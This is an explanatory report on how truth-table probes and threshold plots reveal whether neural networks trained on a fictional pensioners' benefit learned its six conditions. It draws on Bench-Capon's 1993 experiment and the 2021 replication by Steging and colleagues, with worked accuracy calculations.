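# Testing whether a neural network has learned a rule: truth-table probes, threshold plots and their limits

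## Rules, truth tables and probe cases

Truth-table probes and threshold plots test whether a neural network has learned the rule behind the decisions in its training data. A network trained on past applications for a welfare benefit can reproduce nearly all of the decisions and still miss part of the rule that produced them. To check for this, a tester writes cases that vary one requirement of the rule while meeting all the others, and compares the network's answers with those the rule requires. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, used such cases on networks he had trained to decide claims for a fictional pensioners' benefit. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, turned the idea into a general method. Both works belong to the field of artificial intelligence and law, where a correct decision also needs a reason that justifies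 it.

### A small network

The networks in these experiments are feed-forward networks, or multilayer perceptrons, which pass numbers through successive layers of nodes from input to output. The input is a list of features, each one item of information about a case. Steging's lecture slides, *Responsible AI*, give a sample from the pensioners' benefit. The applicant is a woman of 84 who paid four of her last five contributions, is the patient's spouse, is not absent from the UK, has £1,569 in capital and lives 74 miles from the hospital, which treats her spouse as an out-patient. With yes-or-no features written as 1 or 0, the case is a row of twelve numbers. A thirteenth entry, the label, records the decision, which here is "eligible".

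Between input and output lie one or more hidden layers. Each hidden node multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies a curved function to the sum. The networks discussed here end in a single output node. According to scikit-learn's *Neural network models (supervised)*, the documentation of the software that Steging and colleagues used, the final sum z goes through the logistic function:

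g(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 4 gives about 0.98, and a sum of −4 gives about 0.02. Outputs of 0.5 or more count as "eligible" and lower outputs as "refused".

The weights start as random numbers. A training program feeds in labelled cases, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this process many thousands of times. Nobody has to state the rule. Bench-Capon described this as the attraction of the technique, because it requires only classified examples and no understanding of the field they come from.

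Two training runs rarely end with the same weights, because the starting weights differ and, in these experiments, the generated cases differ too. In a longer companion paper with the same main title, Steging and colleagues therefore repeated the data generation, training and testing 50 times and reported averages. The mean output is the network's output averaged over a group of cases and, usually, over repeated runs.

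Accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's answer, after the cut-off at 0.5, matches the label. Testers measure it on held-out cases, which the training program never used. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* explains that a model that only repeated the labels it had seen would score perfectly on the training cases but predict nothing useful about new ones. However, held-out cases normally come from the same source as the training cases and contain the same mixture of easy and hard ones.

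### Conditions and truth tables

The rules consist of several conditions, all of which must hold for the answer to be yes. Each condition is true or false of a case, depending on one or more features. Steging, Renooij and colleagues, in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, rank the six conditions of the pensioners' benefit by expected difficulty for a network.

The easiest conditions are Boolean, which means they depend on a yes-or-no feature. For example, the applicant must be the patient's spouse. A threshold condition compares a quantity with a limit, such as the rule that the applicant's capital must be no more than £3,000. The next type is a count, such as the rule that the applicant must have paid at least four of the last five contributions. After that is a threshold that depends on another feature, such as pensionable age, which in this benefit is 60 for women and 65 for men.

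The last condition is built on exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that is true when exactly one of them is true. The spouse of an in-patient must live less than 50 miles from the hospital, and the spouse of an out-patient must live 50 miles away or more. The applicant meets the condition when exactly one of the statements "the patient is an in-patient" and "the hospital is at least 50 miles away" is true.

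Exclusive-or is difficult for a network because neither input counts consistently for or against the applicant. A long distance helps one spouse and disqualifies another. A network with no hidden layer cannot compute the function at all. To prove this, let a and b be 1 when the respective statement is true and 0 when it is false, and let a positive value of w₁a + w₂b + c mean yes. The answer must be no when both statements are false, so c < 0. It must be yes when only one is true, so w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0. Adding these two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, hence w₁ + w₂ + c > −c > 0. The network therefore also answers yes when both statements are true, which is wrong. The university course text *Breaking Through* shows that one hidden layer is enough to compute the function. If a network with hidden layers misses an exclusive-or condition, its training is therefore the first thing to check, since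 the architecture does not rule the function out.

A truth table lists every combination of true and false inputs with the answer the rule gives for each. Two inputs need four rows, and each further input doubles the number, so n inputs need 2ⁿ rows. Ten inputs need 1,024 rows, which a computer can easily check in full, and twenty need more than a million.

### How a network can score 98% and miss a condition

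Steging and colleagues define a rationale as "the knowledge structure that can justify a decision, such as the rule applied". A rationale is sound if it matches the rule that ought to govern the case. High accuracy does not show whether a trained network decides by that rule or only agrees with it on most cases. Verheij, commenting on the 1993 experiment, observed that rules that mimic past decisions need not be the rules people used to make them.

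An invented example with two conditions shows how the gap arises. Under the rule "C and D", an applicant is eligible if both conditions hold. A test set contains 50 eligible and 50 refused cases. Of the refused, 24 fail C alone, 24 fail both, and only 2 fail D alone. Suppose training has produced a network whose output depends only on C.

| C | D | Answer under the rule | Network's output | Cases in the test set |
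|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| true | false | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| false | true | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| false | false | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The network is right on 98 of the 100 cases, although it is missing half of the rule. D is false in 26 of the 50 refused cases, but in 24 of those C is false too, so a network that uses C alone still refuses them.

When a network applies every other condition perfectly and ignores D, its error rate is the share of test cases that fail only D. The score therefore depends on the mix of cases as much as on the network. If 25 of the 50 refused cases failed only D, the same network would score 75%. Enlarging the test set without changing the mix would leave the score at 98%. Sorting the errors by condition would show that they all fail D, but only a tester who already knew about D would think to sort them that way. The effect also occurs outside toy examples.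 Bench-Capon calculated that four of his six conditions would be enough for about 99% accuracy on his original test cases.

A probe set, which the papers call a dedicated test set, consists of cases in which all conditions but one are satisfied and that one varies, so that it alone decides the answer. To probe for D, the tester writes, say, 100 cases in which C is always true and D is true in half, so that C no longer masks errors on D. The network returns 1 for every case, so its mean output is 1 whether D is true or false. This is correct when D is true, but the rule requires 0 when D is false, so the network gets all 50 of those cases wrong.

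Each condition needs its own probe set. A network that used only D would make no errors on the probe for D, and only the probe for C would show that it ignores C.

For a quantity such as age, the tester uses a plot instead of a table. The tester keeps all the other conditions satisfied and plots the mean output for ages 0 to 100. Under the pensioners' benefit rule, the ideal curve for women stays at 0 below age 60 and jumps to 1 at 60. The turning point, where the output crosses 0.5, is the trained network's effective age limit. The steepness of the curve is harder to interpret. A gentle slope can mean that each network's output rises gradually with age, but averaging 50 networks with sharp jumps at 50 different ages would also produce a slope.

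### The three steps of the 2021 method

Steging and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

1. Measure the accuracy of the trained system, and go on only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge of the field to design probe sets for selected parts of the rationale.
3. Measure the system's performance on those probe sets.

They justify the first step by arguing that nobody will put work into examining the rationale of a system that performs badly. They let the field of application determine the required level of performance, and they allow measures other than accuracy. Ordinary test cases also include applicants who fail several conditions at once, whom the probe sets leave out because at most one condition fails in each probe case.

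The second step requires a person who knows the rule. To test the age condition, Steging and colleagues generated a thousand cases for every combination of gender and age, with age in steps of five years, and filled in the remaining features so that the other five conditions always held. They acknowledge that the method has no general recipe for constructing such sets. A tester can therefore probe only for conditions that somebody has thought of.

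In the third step, the tester checks accuracy on the probe set and compares the outputs with the expected ones in a table or plot. Accuracy alone can mislead here too. If nine in ten probe cases satisfy the condition, a network that answers yes to everything scores 90%. The tester can spot this fault by comparing the mean output for cases that satisfy the condition with the mean for cases that fail it. The authors later added a fourth step, in which they retrain the network on data designed to correct the faults found with the probes.

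None of the steps requires looking at the weights, so the method applies to any system that turns features into a decision. Steging and colleagues compare it to unit testing, where a programmer runs one component on inputs whose correct results are already known. The comparison explains the purpose well but is limited, because a programmer can run a single function in isolation, whereas a network has no separate part labelled "pensionable age". Every probe case runs the whole network, so the tester can isolate a condition only by choosing the inputs. The results describe the network's answers to certain cases, and Steging and colleagues write only that performance on the probe sets "partially exposes" how well the network has captured the rationale. Even if the answers matched in every case, it would remain an open question whether that amounts to having a rationale.

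### Why the experiments use artificial cases

These tests require the tester to know the true rule, which is often uncertain for real decisions. Bench-Capon said he invented a benefit because, in a poorly understood field of law, nobody can say whether a network has arrived at the right rationale. He wrote a program that generated cases from six stated conditions, which also let him decide how many cases should fail each condition. Every label in such data follows from the rule, so a network that disagrees with a label is wrong. That can't be assumed with records of real decisions, which contain mistakes.

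Real cases also take a lot of work to prepare. Steging, Renooij and Verheij generated artificial court cases instead, noting in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* that legal experts have to extract the relevant factors from written judgments by hand.

The legal scholar Dan Hunter argued in 1999 that Bench-Capon's networks were not really legal networks, since their training and test cases were generated from rules and the networks could at most reproduce a doctrine that someone had already written down. Verheij thinks Hunter missed the importance of the results for law, but concedes that the networks do not respond to new circumstances or landmark precedents, and that the values that guide legal decisions play no part in them.

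The objection that the cases are artificial matters little to the narrower question of whether high accuracy proves that a network has learned the rule. A single network that scores 99% while ignoring a known condition shows that it does not, even if the condition is fictional. Artificial cases are a much weaker guide to how often networks ignore a condition in practice, because that depends on how often real applicants fail only one condition, and in generated data the experimenter sets that proportion.

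## The 1993 pensioners' benefit experiment

Bench-Capon invented the pensioners' benefit to test how well neural networks handle open texture in law. A legal term has open texture when it clearly applies to some things but its meaning leaves other cases unsettled. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated this with an imaginary rule banning vehicles from a park. Hart held that rules have a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertainty, as Schauer explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes a real English case from 1951. A man had fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and pulled it down a road behind his tractor, although the law required any "vehicle" used on a road to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle,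 but the appeal court ruled that it was.

Nobody can write a complete rule for such a term in advance. Earlier computer systems left the decision to the user, encoded an expert's judgement or reasoned from past cases. Bench-Capon objected that all these approaches needed an expert and much skilled labour. A network trained on past decisions seemed to need neither. He therefore asked whether a network could classify the cases, whether someone examining it could find an acceptable rationale, and whether rules could be derived from it.

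The conditions of the benefit are precise, so strictly speaking it has no open texture. Bench-Capon replied that the problem looks open-textured to anyone who does not know the conditions. He also ran similar experiments with the sharp limits blurred and got broadly the same results. Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006) suggest in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* that each condition can be a workable version of a vaguer concept, with the age limits standing for "elderly" and the capital limit for "insufficient capital resources".

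### The rule, the data and the networks

The table gives the six conditions in words and in logic, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| Condition | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The applicant is of pensionable age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man | (female ∧ age ≥ 60) ∨ (male ∧ age ≥ 65) |
| Contributions | The applicant paid at least four of the last five contributions | number paid ≥ 4 |
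| Spouse | The applicant is the patient's spouse | spouse |
| Absence | The applicant is not absent from the UK | ¬absent |
| Capital | The applicant has no more than £3,000 | capital ≤ 3,000 |
| Distance | The hospital is near for an in-patient's spouse and far for an out-patient's | (in-patient ∧ distance < 50) ∨ (out-patient ∧ distance ≥ 50) |

The logical versions follow Steging and colleagues, except that their formula for capital refuses an applicant with exactly £3,000, whom the original wording admits.

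Bench-Capon added 52 noise features, which had no effect on the decision, to the twelve relevant ones to see whether irrelevant information would impair the networks' performance. Each case therefore had 64 inputs.

His program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. For each eligible case, it chose random values within the limits that each condition allows. It divided the 1,200 refused cases equally among the six conditions, designing 200 to fail the age condition, 200 to fail the contributions condition, and so on. It chose the other values in each refused case at random, so most refused applicants failed other conditions as well. Such data is a many-failure set. The same program, started from a different random number, produced 2,000 test cases.

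Bench-Capon trained networks of several shapes, found that the shape made little difference, and reported on three. The first had one hidden layer of 12 nodes, the second had two layers of 24 and 6 nodes, and the third had three layers of 24, 10 and 3 nodes. Their accuracies on the test cases were 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%, or 15, 22 and 25 errors in 2,000 cases. He thought this performance might be acceptable even for a legal application.

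### What the age and distance probes showed

Bench-Capon probed the age condition by varying the applicant's age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, separately for men and women, with the other five conditions satisfied. Ideally, the network's output would jump from 0 to 1 at pensionable age.

For the networks with one and two hidden layers, the plots of output against age were nearly flat lines close to 1. The output was the same for men and women, and even a ten-year-old would have qualified for the pensioners' benefit. In the network with three hidden layers, the output rose with age but crossed 0.5 at far too young an age, and the gap between the crossing points for men and women was fifteen years instead of five.

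The networks did worse on the distance condition. When Bench-Capon varied the distance for in-patients and out-patients, all three networks again gave a flat line close to 1, as if every applicant lived at a suitable distance from the hospital.

The least accurate network was thus the only one that used age at all. Anyone choosing among the three by test accuracy would have picked a network that did not use age, sex or distance. However, Bench-Capon reported only one set of curves for each network, and Steging and colleagues point out that he did not specify how many probe cases he used or exactly how he constructed them. It is therefore unclear whether a second training run with three hidden layers would also have produced a network that used age. Their 2021 replication used repeated runs and larger training sets.

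### How four conditions can give 99% accuracy

Bench-Capon explained the high scores with a calculation. He assumed that in cases that should be refused, each condition other than the one designed to fail also fails by chance half the time. A network that checks only the spouse condition and ignores the other five would correctly refuse the 200 cases designed to fail that condition. It would also refuse the half of the remaining 1,000 in which the applicant happens not to be the spouse. In total, it would get 700 of the 1,200 cases right.

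Each further condition the network learns lets it reject the 200 cases designed to fail that condition, plus half of the other ineligible cases it would otherwise accept. A network that has learned k conditions wrongly accepts (1,200 − 200k) / 2ᵏ ineligible cases. It makes no errors on the 1,200 eligible cases, since they meet all six conditions.

| Conditions known | Refused cases designed to fail one of them | Other refused cases caught by chance | Refused cases missed | Accuracy on all 2,400 cases |
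|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 500 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 200 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 600 | 525 | 75 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 800 | 375 | 25 | 99.0% |

A rule with four conditions misclassifies only 25 of 2,400 cases. Bench-Capon gave its accuracy as 98.95%, very close to what his networks achieved.

Some conditions fail by chance much more often than half the time, which makes the missing ones even harder to notice. The following calculation is this report's own. It uses the generator that Steging and colleagues published in 2023, which fills in the remaining features of a refused case at random across their full ranges. The chances that such a case meets the four conditions other than age and distance are:

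- Contributions: 6/32. Five yes-or-no entries have 32 equally likely patterns, of which one has five payments and five have exactly four.
- Spouse: 1/2.
- Absence: 1/2.
- Capital: about 0.3, because the amounts run from £0 to £10,000 and the limit is £3,000.

The chance of meeting all four conditions is 6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.3, or about 0.014. A network that applies these four perfectly and ignores age and distance can go wrong only on the 400 cases designed to fail the age or distance condition. It wrongly accepts about 400 × 0.014 = 5.6 of those. Ignoring a third of the rule therefore lowers its accuracy by about 0.23 percentage points, to 99.77%, which is still higher than that of any of Bench-Capon's three networks.

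It is uncertain which assumption fits the 1993 data. Bench-Capon wrote that the program generated the other values randomly, which matches the published generator. In later papers on the same benefit, he and his co-authors wrote that the program decided separately and at random whether a case satisfied each remaining condition, which fits the even odds in his calculation. Steging and colleagues put the average at 4.1 failed conditions per refused case. By this report's calculation, even odds would give 3.5 and random feature values about 4.0.

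The difference affects how many of the networks' errors the two missing conditions can explain. With even odds, ignoring age and distance would produce about 21 errors in 2,000 test cases, and the networks made between 15 and 25. With random feature values, it would produce only about five, so most of the errors must have had other causes. The difference doesn't affect the age and distance curves, because Bench-Capon obtained them directly from the networks.

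He wrote of the calculation, "This, of course, proves little," since it relies on assumptions about how the failed conditions are distributed. He therefore ran the same networks on a single-failure set, in which each refused case fails exactly one condition, so no other failed condition can hide a mistake. Accuracy fell to 72.25% for one hidden layer, 76.67% for two and 74.33% for three.

The two missing conditions don't fully explain these low scores. If half of the single-failure cases were eligible, as in Bench-Capon's other sets, a network that had not learned the age and distance conditions but had learned the other four would still score 83.3%, so the networks must also have made mistakes on those four. Some of these mistakes may involve the contributions condition, for which he published no curve, but an overall score cannot show which condition was responsible.

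### Retraining on single-failure data

Bench-Capon next trained new networks on 1,200 eligible cases and 1,200 refused cases that each failed only one condition. The network with three hidden layers did not converge, meaning its outputs never came close enough to the labels on enough training cases. Its performance stayed not much above 80%. The other two networks learned the task, and the table compares them with the original networks.

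| Hidden layers | Training set | Accuracy on many-failure test | Accuracy on single-failure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | many-failure | 99.25% | 72.25% |
| Two | many-failure | 98.90% | 76.67% |
| Three | many-failure | 98.75% | 74.33% |
| One | single-failure | 99.25% | 97.91% |
| Two | single-failure | 99.00% | 98.08% |

After retraining, the network with one hidden layer still scored 99.25% on the original test, but its score on the single-failure test rose by more than 25 percentage points.

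The curves improved too. The output now rose steeply with age, and the turning points for women and men were the correct five years apart, but both were fifteen years too early, at 45 and 50. The distance curve for in-patients was almost exact. The curve for out-patients turned at about 40 miles instead of 50, so the network accepted both kinds of applicant at 40 miles. Bench-Capon called the rationale "much more acceptable, if still imperfect".

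Bench-Capon did not explain why the age limits came out so low. A rough calculation made for this report shows that the error lowers accuracy only slightly, even on single-failure data. If ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, as in the published generator, about 25 of the 100 or so women who fail on age are between 45 and 59, and about 23 of the men who fail on age are between 50 and 64. Accepting all of them adds 48 errors in 2,400 cases, or 2%. Accepting out-patients' spouses who live between 40 and 49 miles away adds another 0.8%. The total of 2.8% is somewhat above the error rates of about 2% that Bench-Capon measured, but the agreement is reasonable given that the turning points were read off a graph. A network can therefore score 98% on the harder test with an age limit that is wrong by fifteen years, and only the plot shows how large the mistake is.

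### Bench-Capon's conclusions

Bench-Capon concluded that a network's high performance does not prove that its rationale is sound. His strongest evidence is the pair of networks with one hidden layer. Both scored 99.25% on the original test, but one ignored age, while the other, after retraining, had a much better rationale. Each kind of network also did well on test data that resembled its own training data, so a tester with only that kind of data would have seen nothing wrong.

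Checking whether a network has learned the rule therefore requires independent knowledge of the rule. Bench-Capon knew that the networks had missed two conditions only because he had written all six. Otherwise, he argued, nobody could have said that the four conditions they had found were not the whole rule. When he examined the weights, nothing suggested that the applicant's sex mattered more than some of the noise features. He found the effect of sex only because he knew that it should alter the age limit and tested for that. He also tried to rank the features by training an inverted network, with mixed success.

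This weakens the original case for using networks, which was that nobody would need to understand the field. Bench-Capon showed that networks could reach a better rationale with the right training examples, but someone had to know the conditions to prepare those examples. He remarked that the work then starts to resemble the cycle of generating, testing and refining that people use to build ordinary rule-based systems.

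He thought law was harder for networks than speech or handwriting recognition, where they had been most successful. In those fields the inputs are all of one kind and contribute to the answer in similar ways, whereas in law the effect of one feature often depends on the value of another, as in the age and distance conditions.

How much this matters in practice depends on which training set real claims resemble. Bench-Capon argued that people are likely to claim a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it. Refused claimants would then fail one or two conditions, and only narrowly. Real claims would look more like the single-failure data, which produced the better networks. But he did not consider the argument conclusive, because it assumes that claimants roughly understand the conditions. Someone who does not know about the capital limit will apply regardless of their savings.

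Cases that narrowly fail a condition should help a network place the limit correctly. In Bench-Capon's generated data, a man who fails the age condition may be any age from 0 to 64, and few such cases fall near 65. Real claims for a pensioners' benefit would presumably include many people in their early sixties and almost no children. Bench-Capon concluded that a network is more likely to identify a condition correctly when a higher proportion of cases are near the boundary.

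Many of the decisions in real records are wrong, a disadvantage that his argument leaves out. Možina and colleagues cite research suggesting that 20% may be a low estimate of the error rate for decisions in routine administrative law. They also quote a British parliamentary committee that put the rate for one disability benefit at 50%. A network trained on such records could learn the officials' mistakes along with the rule.

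### Rule learners on the same benefit

Other researchers used the benefit to test programs that produce explicit rules, which a reader can compare directly with the six conditions without probe cases. These programs also achieved high accuracy while missing some of the conditions, much as the networks had.

Možina and colleagues began with CN2, an established program that searches for if-then rules. They trained it on 70% of 2,400 cases and tested it on the rest. The co-authors who ran the experiment did not know the conditions in advance. CN2 reached 99% accuracy with six rules. Four of them captured the spouse, absence and capital conditions and the age limit for women, with slight inaccuracies. The fifth refused applicants who had missed two particular contributions, although stating that condition fully takes ten such rules, one for each pair of years. The sixth wrongly refused everyone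 over 89, and none of the rules covered distance.

The program also failed to learn that the applicant's sex mattered, but this was because of the data. Možina and colleagues found that every man between 60 and 65 who was refused for his age also failed another condition. The higher age limit for men therefore decided none of the cases, and a program could classify all of them correctly without it. By this report's calculation, that is the normal result for many-failure data. About eight of the 2,400 cases would be men aged 60 to 64 whom the generator had designed to fail on age. Each would have a 1 in 32 chance of meeting all five other conditions if the odds for each condition were even, and a lower chance if the feature values were random. Most data sets of this size would contain no such man who met all five, and no method could learn the difference between the sexes from them without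 outside help.

The researchers then provided this help through an expert's arguments. Their program picked the case it misclassified most often, the expert explained why the decision in that case was correct, and the program learned again with the explanation as a constraint. For example, the expert explained that one applicant was ineligible because the hospital was too far away for an in-patient. After seven explained cases, the program made one error in 720 test cases, an accuracy of 99.8%. The wrong rule about people over 89 had disappeared. The program now had both halves of the distance condition, though with a limit of 735 instead of the 750 used in this version of the data, and five rules that approximated the contributions condition.

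The method needs far less knowledge than rebuilding the whole training set, because the expert only has to explain individual decisions that the program selects. But it stops when the program no longer finds misclassified cases in its own checks, so it cannot reveal a condition that decides none of the cases. The separate age limit for men was still missing at the end.

An earlier study, *An Experiment in Discovering Association Rules in the Legal Domain* (Bench-Capon, Coenen and Leng, 2000), used prior knowledge of the rules to prepare the data. It applied a technique that shops use to find out which products customers buy together. The technique accepts only yes-or-no features, so the researchers used the limits they already knew to divide age into three bands and distance into "near" and "far". They also removed the noise features. From 1,200 cases, the program learned that applicants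 under 60 do not qualify, and that neither does the spouse of an in-patient in a distant hospital. It missed most of the other grounds for refusal, such as not being the patient's spouse, because it could only link features that are present.

The researchers had deliberately set one limit slightly wrong, putting men of exactly 65 in the band that should have ended at 64. The resulting rule, that men in the band do not qualify, held in only 10 of 13 cases. The three exceptions were the men of 65, and Bench-Capon and colleagues noted that anyone who looked at them could find the true limit. So an approximate idea of the rule can be enough to start with, if someone examines the exceptions.

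Different programs missed different conditions. *Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain* (Johnston and Governatori, 2003) reports 99.8% accuracy for a set of rules that left out contributions, and 82% on single-failure data. For *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023), Paulino-Passos and Toni trained decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, on 2,000 published many-failure cases. The trees reached 99.6%. Paulino-Passos and Toni also print an explanation of one case from a related model built on the trees' questions. It lists age, one contribution, spouse, absence and capital but neither distance nor patient type. They did not set out to evaluate the rationale, and one explanation does not show that the model ignored distance. Ignoring it would barely have lowered accuracy, though, because by this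 report's calculation only about one case in a set of 2,000 would fail the distance condition and meet the other five.

In *PADUA* (2009), Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen studied the effect of wrong decisions using a different fictional benefit, a housing allowance for retired people. The allowance has similar conditions on age, capital and contributions but no distance condition, so the results are not directly comparable with those of 1993. In their system, two programs, each with its own collection of past cases, argue about whether a new applicant qualifies. A third of the cases in each collection were wrongly decided, and each collection contained a different systematic mistake. In one, men were awarded the allowance from the age of 60, and in the other, decisions were too generous to certain people living abroad. The debates still reached the correct decision in about 93% to 96% of test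 cases, depending on which program argued for the award.

The programs again had trouble with the contributions condition, which required three payments in the last five years. One program relied on past decisions that had wrongly counted a sixth year. In one debate, the programs treated each year as a separate feature and reached the wrong decision after 30 moves. They decided the same case correctly when they first debated separately whether the applicant had paid enough contributions, then used the answer in the main debate. Wardeh and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to identify in advance which concepts need a separate debate.

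## The 2021 replication: plotting output against age and distance

Chance or too little training data could have caused the failures that Bench-Capon found in 1993. In 2021, Steging and colleagues tested both explanations by repeating the experiment with modern software, larger training sets and many runs.

### The networks and their scores

The 2021 replication kept the 64 inputs and three network shapes of 1993, and trained the networks in scikit-learn with Adam, a widely used method for adjusting weights. Some networks learned from 2,400 cases, as in 1993, and others from 50,000. Training sets of each size came in a many-failure and a single-failure version. The replication ran every combination 50 times, with newly generated data each time.

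The 2021 replication also reports accuracy on the probe sets for the age and distance conditions, which Bench-Capon had only plotted. Each probe set held 40,000 cases. The age set had a thousand for each combination of sex and age, in five-year steps, and the distance set had a thousand for each combination of patient type and distance, in five-mile steps. The table gives mean accuracies for networks with one hidden layer. The last two rows, added for this report, show the accuracy of a system that gives every applicant the same answer.

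| Training set | Many-failure test | Single-failure test | Age-gender probe | Patient-distance probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 many-failure | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 many-failure | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |
| (refuse everyone) | 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 50% |
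| (accept everyone) | 50% | 50% | 42.5% | 50% |

The failures of 1993 recurred in the replication, so they were not accidents of one run. A shortage of data was only part of the cause. Increasing the number of many-failure training cases twentyfold raised the probe scores by 8 and 14 points, while training on 2,400 single-failure cases raised them by about 35. Yet the networks trained on single-failure cases scored lowest in the table on the ordinary many-failure test.

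Retraining helped less than it had in 1993, when the network with one hidden layer reached 97.91% on the single-failure test and its accuracy on the many-failure test did not fall. The reason is hard to find because Bench-Capon did not publish his learning rate or other settings.

Networks with two or three hidden layers scored within about five points of those in the table, with one exception. Three-layer networks trained on 2,400 single-failure cases averaged only 74.57% on the patient-distance probe, about 11 points below the one-layer networks. Their results also varied much more from run to run. On the many-failure test, they averaged 93.95% with a standard deviation of 9.03 points, compared with less than one point for the one- and two-layer networks. A few failed runs could explain this spread. By this report's calculation, two runs stuck at 50% and 48 near 95.8% would produce almost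 exactly that mean and standard deviation. Bench-Capon's three-layer network, which failed to converge on the same kind of data, may have been a similar occasional failure.

### Reading the scores against constant answers

The networks in the first row scored 52% on the age-gender probe. A system that refused everyone would score 57.5%, because 42.5% of the cases are eligible, so the networks' score is not evidence that they had half learned the condition. The published figure of 42.5% fits a grid of ages from 5 to 100 in steps of five, where nine of the women's ages and eight of the men's qualify, or 17 of the 40 combinations.

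The networks did not refuse everyone, however. All the other conditions hold in the probe cases, so a network that ignores age accepts every applicant and scores 42.5%. The networks scored about ten points higher, and since each combination of age and sex is worth 2.5 points, they got about four more combinations right. By this report's calculation, a network with an age limit of 15 for both sexes would score 52.5%. One with a limit of 25 would score 62.5%, the middle of the 60% to 65% range that the three shapes reached with 50,000 many-failure cases. These are only equivalents, because an average over 50 runs does not show where each network went wrong, but they show how little of the age condition such scores represent.

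Bench-Capon's retrained networks from 1993 had turning points of 45 for women and 50 for men. By the same arithmetic, they would have misjudged three ages for each sex on this grid and scored 85%. The replication networks trained on the same amount of single-failure data scored between 84% and 86%.

Half of the cases in the patient-distance probe are eligible, so either constant answer earns 50%. The networks trained on 2,400 many-failure cases averaged 50.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. Practically every run scored about 50%, which rules out a mixture of good and bad runs. The networks could still have used distance, because one that accepted everyone living less than 50 miles away would be right about every in-patient's spouse and wrong about every out-patient's, and would also score 50%. Plotting output against distance distinguishes this from accepting everyone. Rijsbosch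 did so for 100 new runs in *Responsible AI: Behind the Rationale of Neural Networks*, a bachelor's thesis that Steging supervised. After many-failure training, the plot was a straight line at 1, so the networks did accept everyone.

As calculated earlier, a network that ignores age and distance but applies the other four conditions perfectly would score 83.3% on the single-failure test. The networks trained on 2,400 many-failure cases scored about 72%. Their total error on the many-failure test was only about 1%, so they refused almost no eligible applicants, and nearly all the additional mistakes must be wrong acceptances. For a score of 72%, they must have accepted about a third of the applicants who fail one of the four conditions they had supposedly learned.

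With 50,000 many-failure cases, the networks scored 81% to 83%, which is misleadingly close to the prediction. Their probe scores show that they had learned a little about age and distance. Had they also applied the other four conditions perfectly, the one-layer networks would have scored about 88%, by this report's calculation, instead of 81%. They still accepted roughly one in five applicants who failed only one of those four.

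Rijsbosch measured this directly by building a probe set for each of the six conditions. The one-layer networks, trained on 2,400 many-failure cases, had these accuracies:

| Condition | Accuracy on its probe set |
|---|---|
| Age | 59.15% |
| Contributions | 76.87% |
| Spouse | 84.48% |
| Absence | 85.18% |
| Capital | 78.77% |
| Distance | 50.53% |

Even on the two yes-or-no conditions, the probe scores were well below 100%. The networks had therefore not learned exactly four conditions, although Bench-Capon's calculation showed that four are enough for 99% accuracy. They appear to have weighed several grounds for refusal together, so that they refused applicants with two or three failings but often accepted those with only one.

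Rijsbosch found a similar pattern with a rule simplified from the real conditions for Dutch childcare benefit. One-layer networks trained on 28,000 many-failure cases scored 98.57% on the ordinary test and 82.92% on the single-failure test. They scored about 98% on the probes for two yes-or-no conditions, but only 62.85% on the probe for the condition requiring Dutch nationality or a valid residence permit.

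### The version with two conditions

The full benefit has so many conditions that it is difficult to say why a network misses one. Steging and colleagues therefore made a version with only the age and distance conditions. They removed the 52 noise features and the eight features that belonged to the other conditions, leaving age, sex, patient type and distance. The network shapes and the 50,000 training cases stayed the same.

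The networks now did well on both conditions. After many-failure training, the one-layer networks scored 99.12% on the many-failure test, 98.20% on the single-failure test, 99.68% on the age-gender probe and 97.75% on the patient-distance probe. Scores were similar after single-failure training. The patient-distance probe has 3,234 cases, which pair each of 42 combinations of distance and patient type with each of the 77 qualifying combinations of age and sex. Getting one distance wrong for one type of patient would lower the score by 2.4 points, so a typical network seems to have made about one such mistake, presumably next to the 50-mile limit.

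This result shows that networks of these shapes can learn both an exclusive-or condition and a threshold that depends on sex, so Steging and colleagues point to the data as the explanation. In the two-condition version, a refused applicant can fail at most two conditions, only one more than in single-failure data.

The effect on the training data is larger than that comparison suggests. A network can learn the distance condition only from cases where distance affects the outcome, and the clearest of these are refused cases that fail on distance alone. The following table shows this report's own calculation from the published generator alongside the probe scores of the one-layer networks.

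| Training set | Refused on distance alone | Patient-distance probe | Refused on age alone | Age-gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 many-failure | about 1 | 50.05% | about 1 | 52.14% |
| 50,000 many-failure | about 22 | 64.44% | about 29 | 60.22% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 200 | 85.77% | 200 | 86.40% |
| 50,000 single-failure | about 4,170 | 97.17% | about 4,170 | 98.51% |
| Two conditions, many-failure | about 4,770 | 97.75% | about 6,250 | 99.68% |
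| Two conditions, single-failure | 12,500 | 98.04% | 12,500 | 99.67% |

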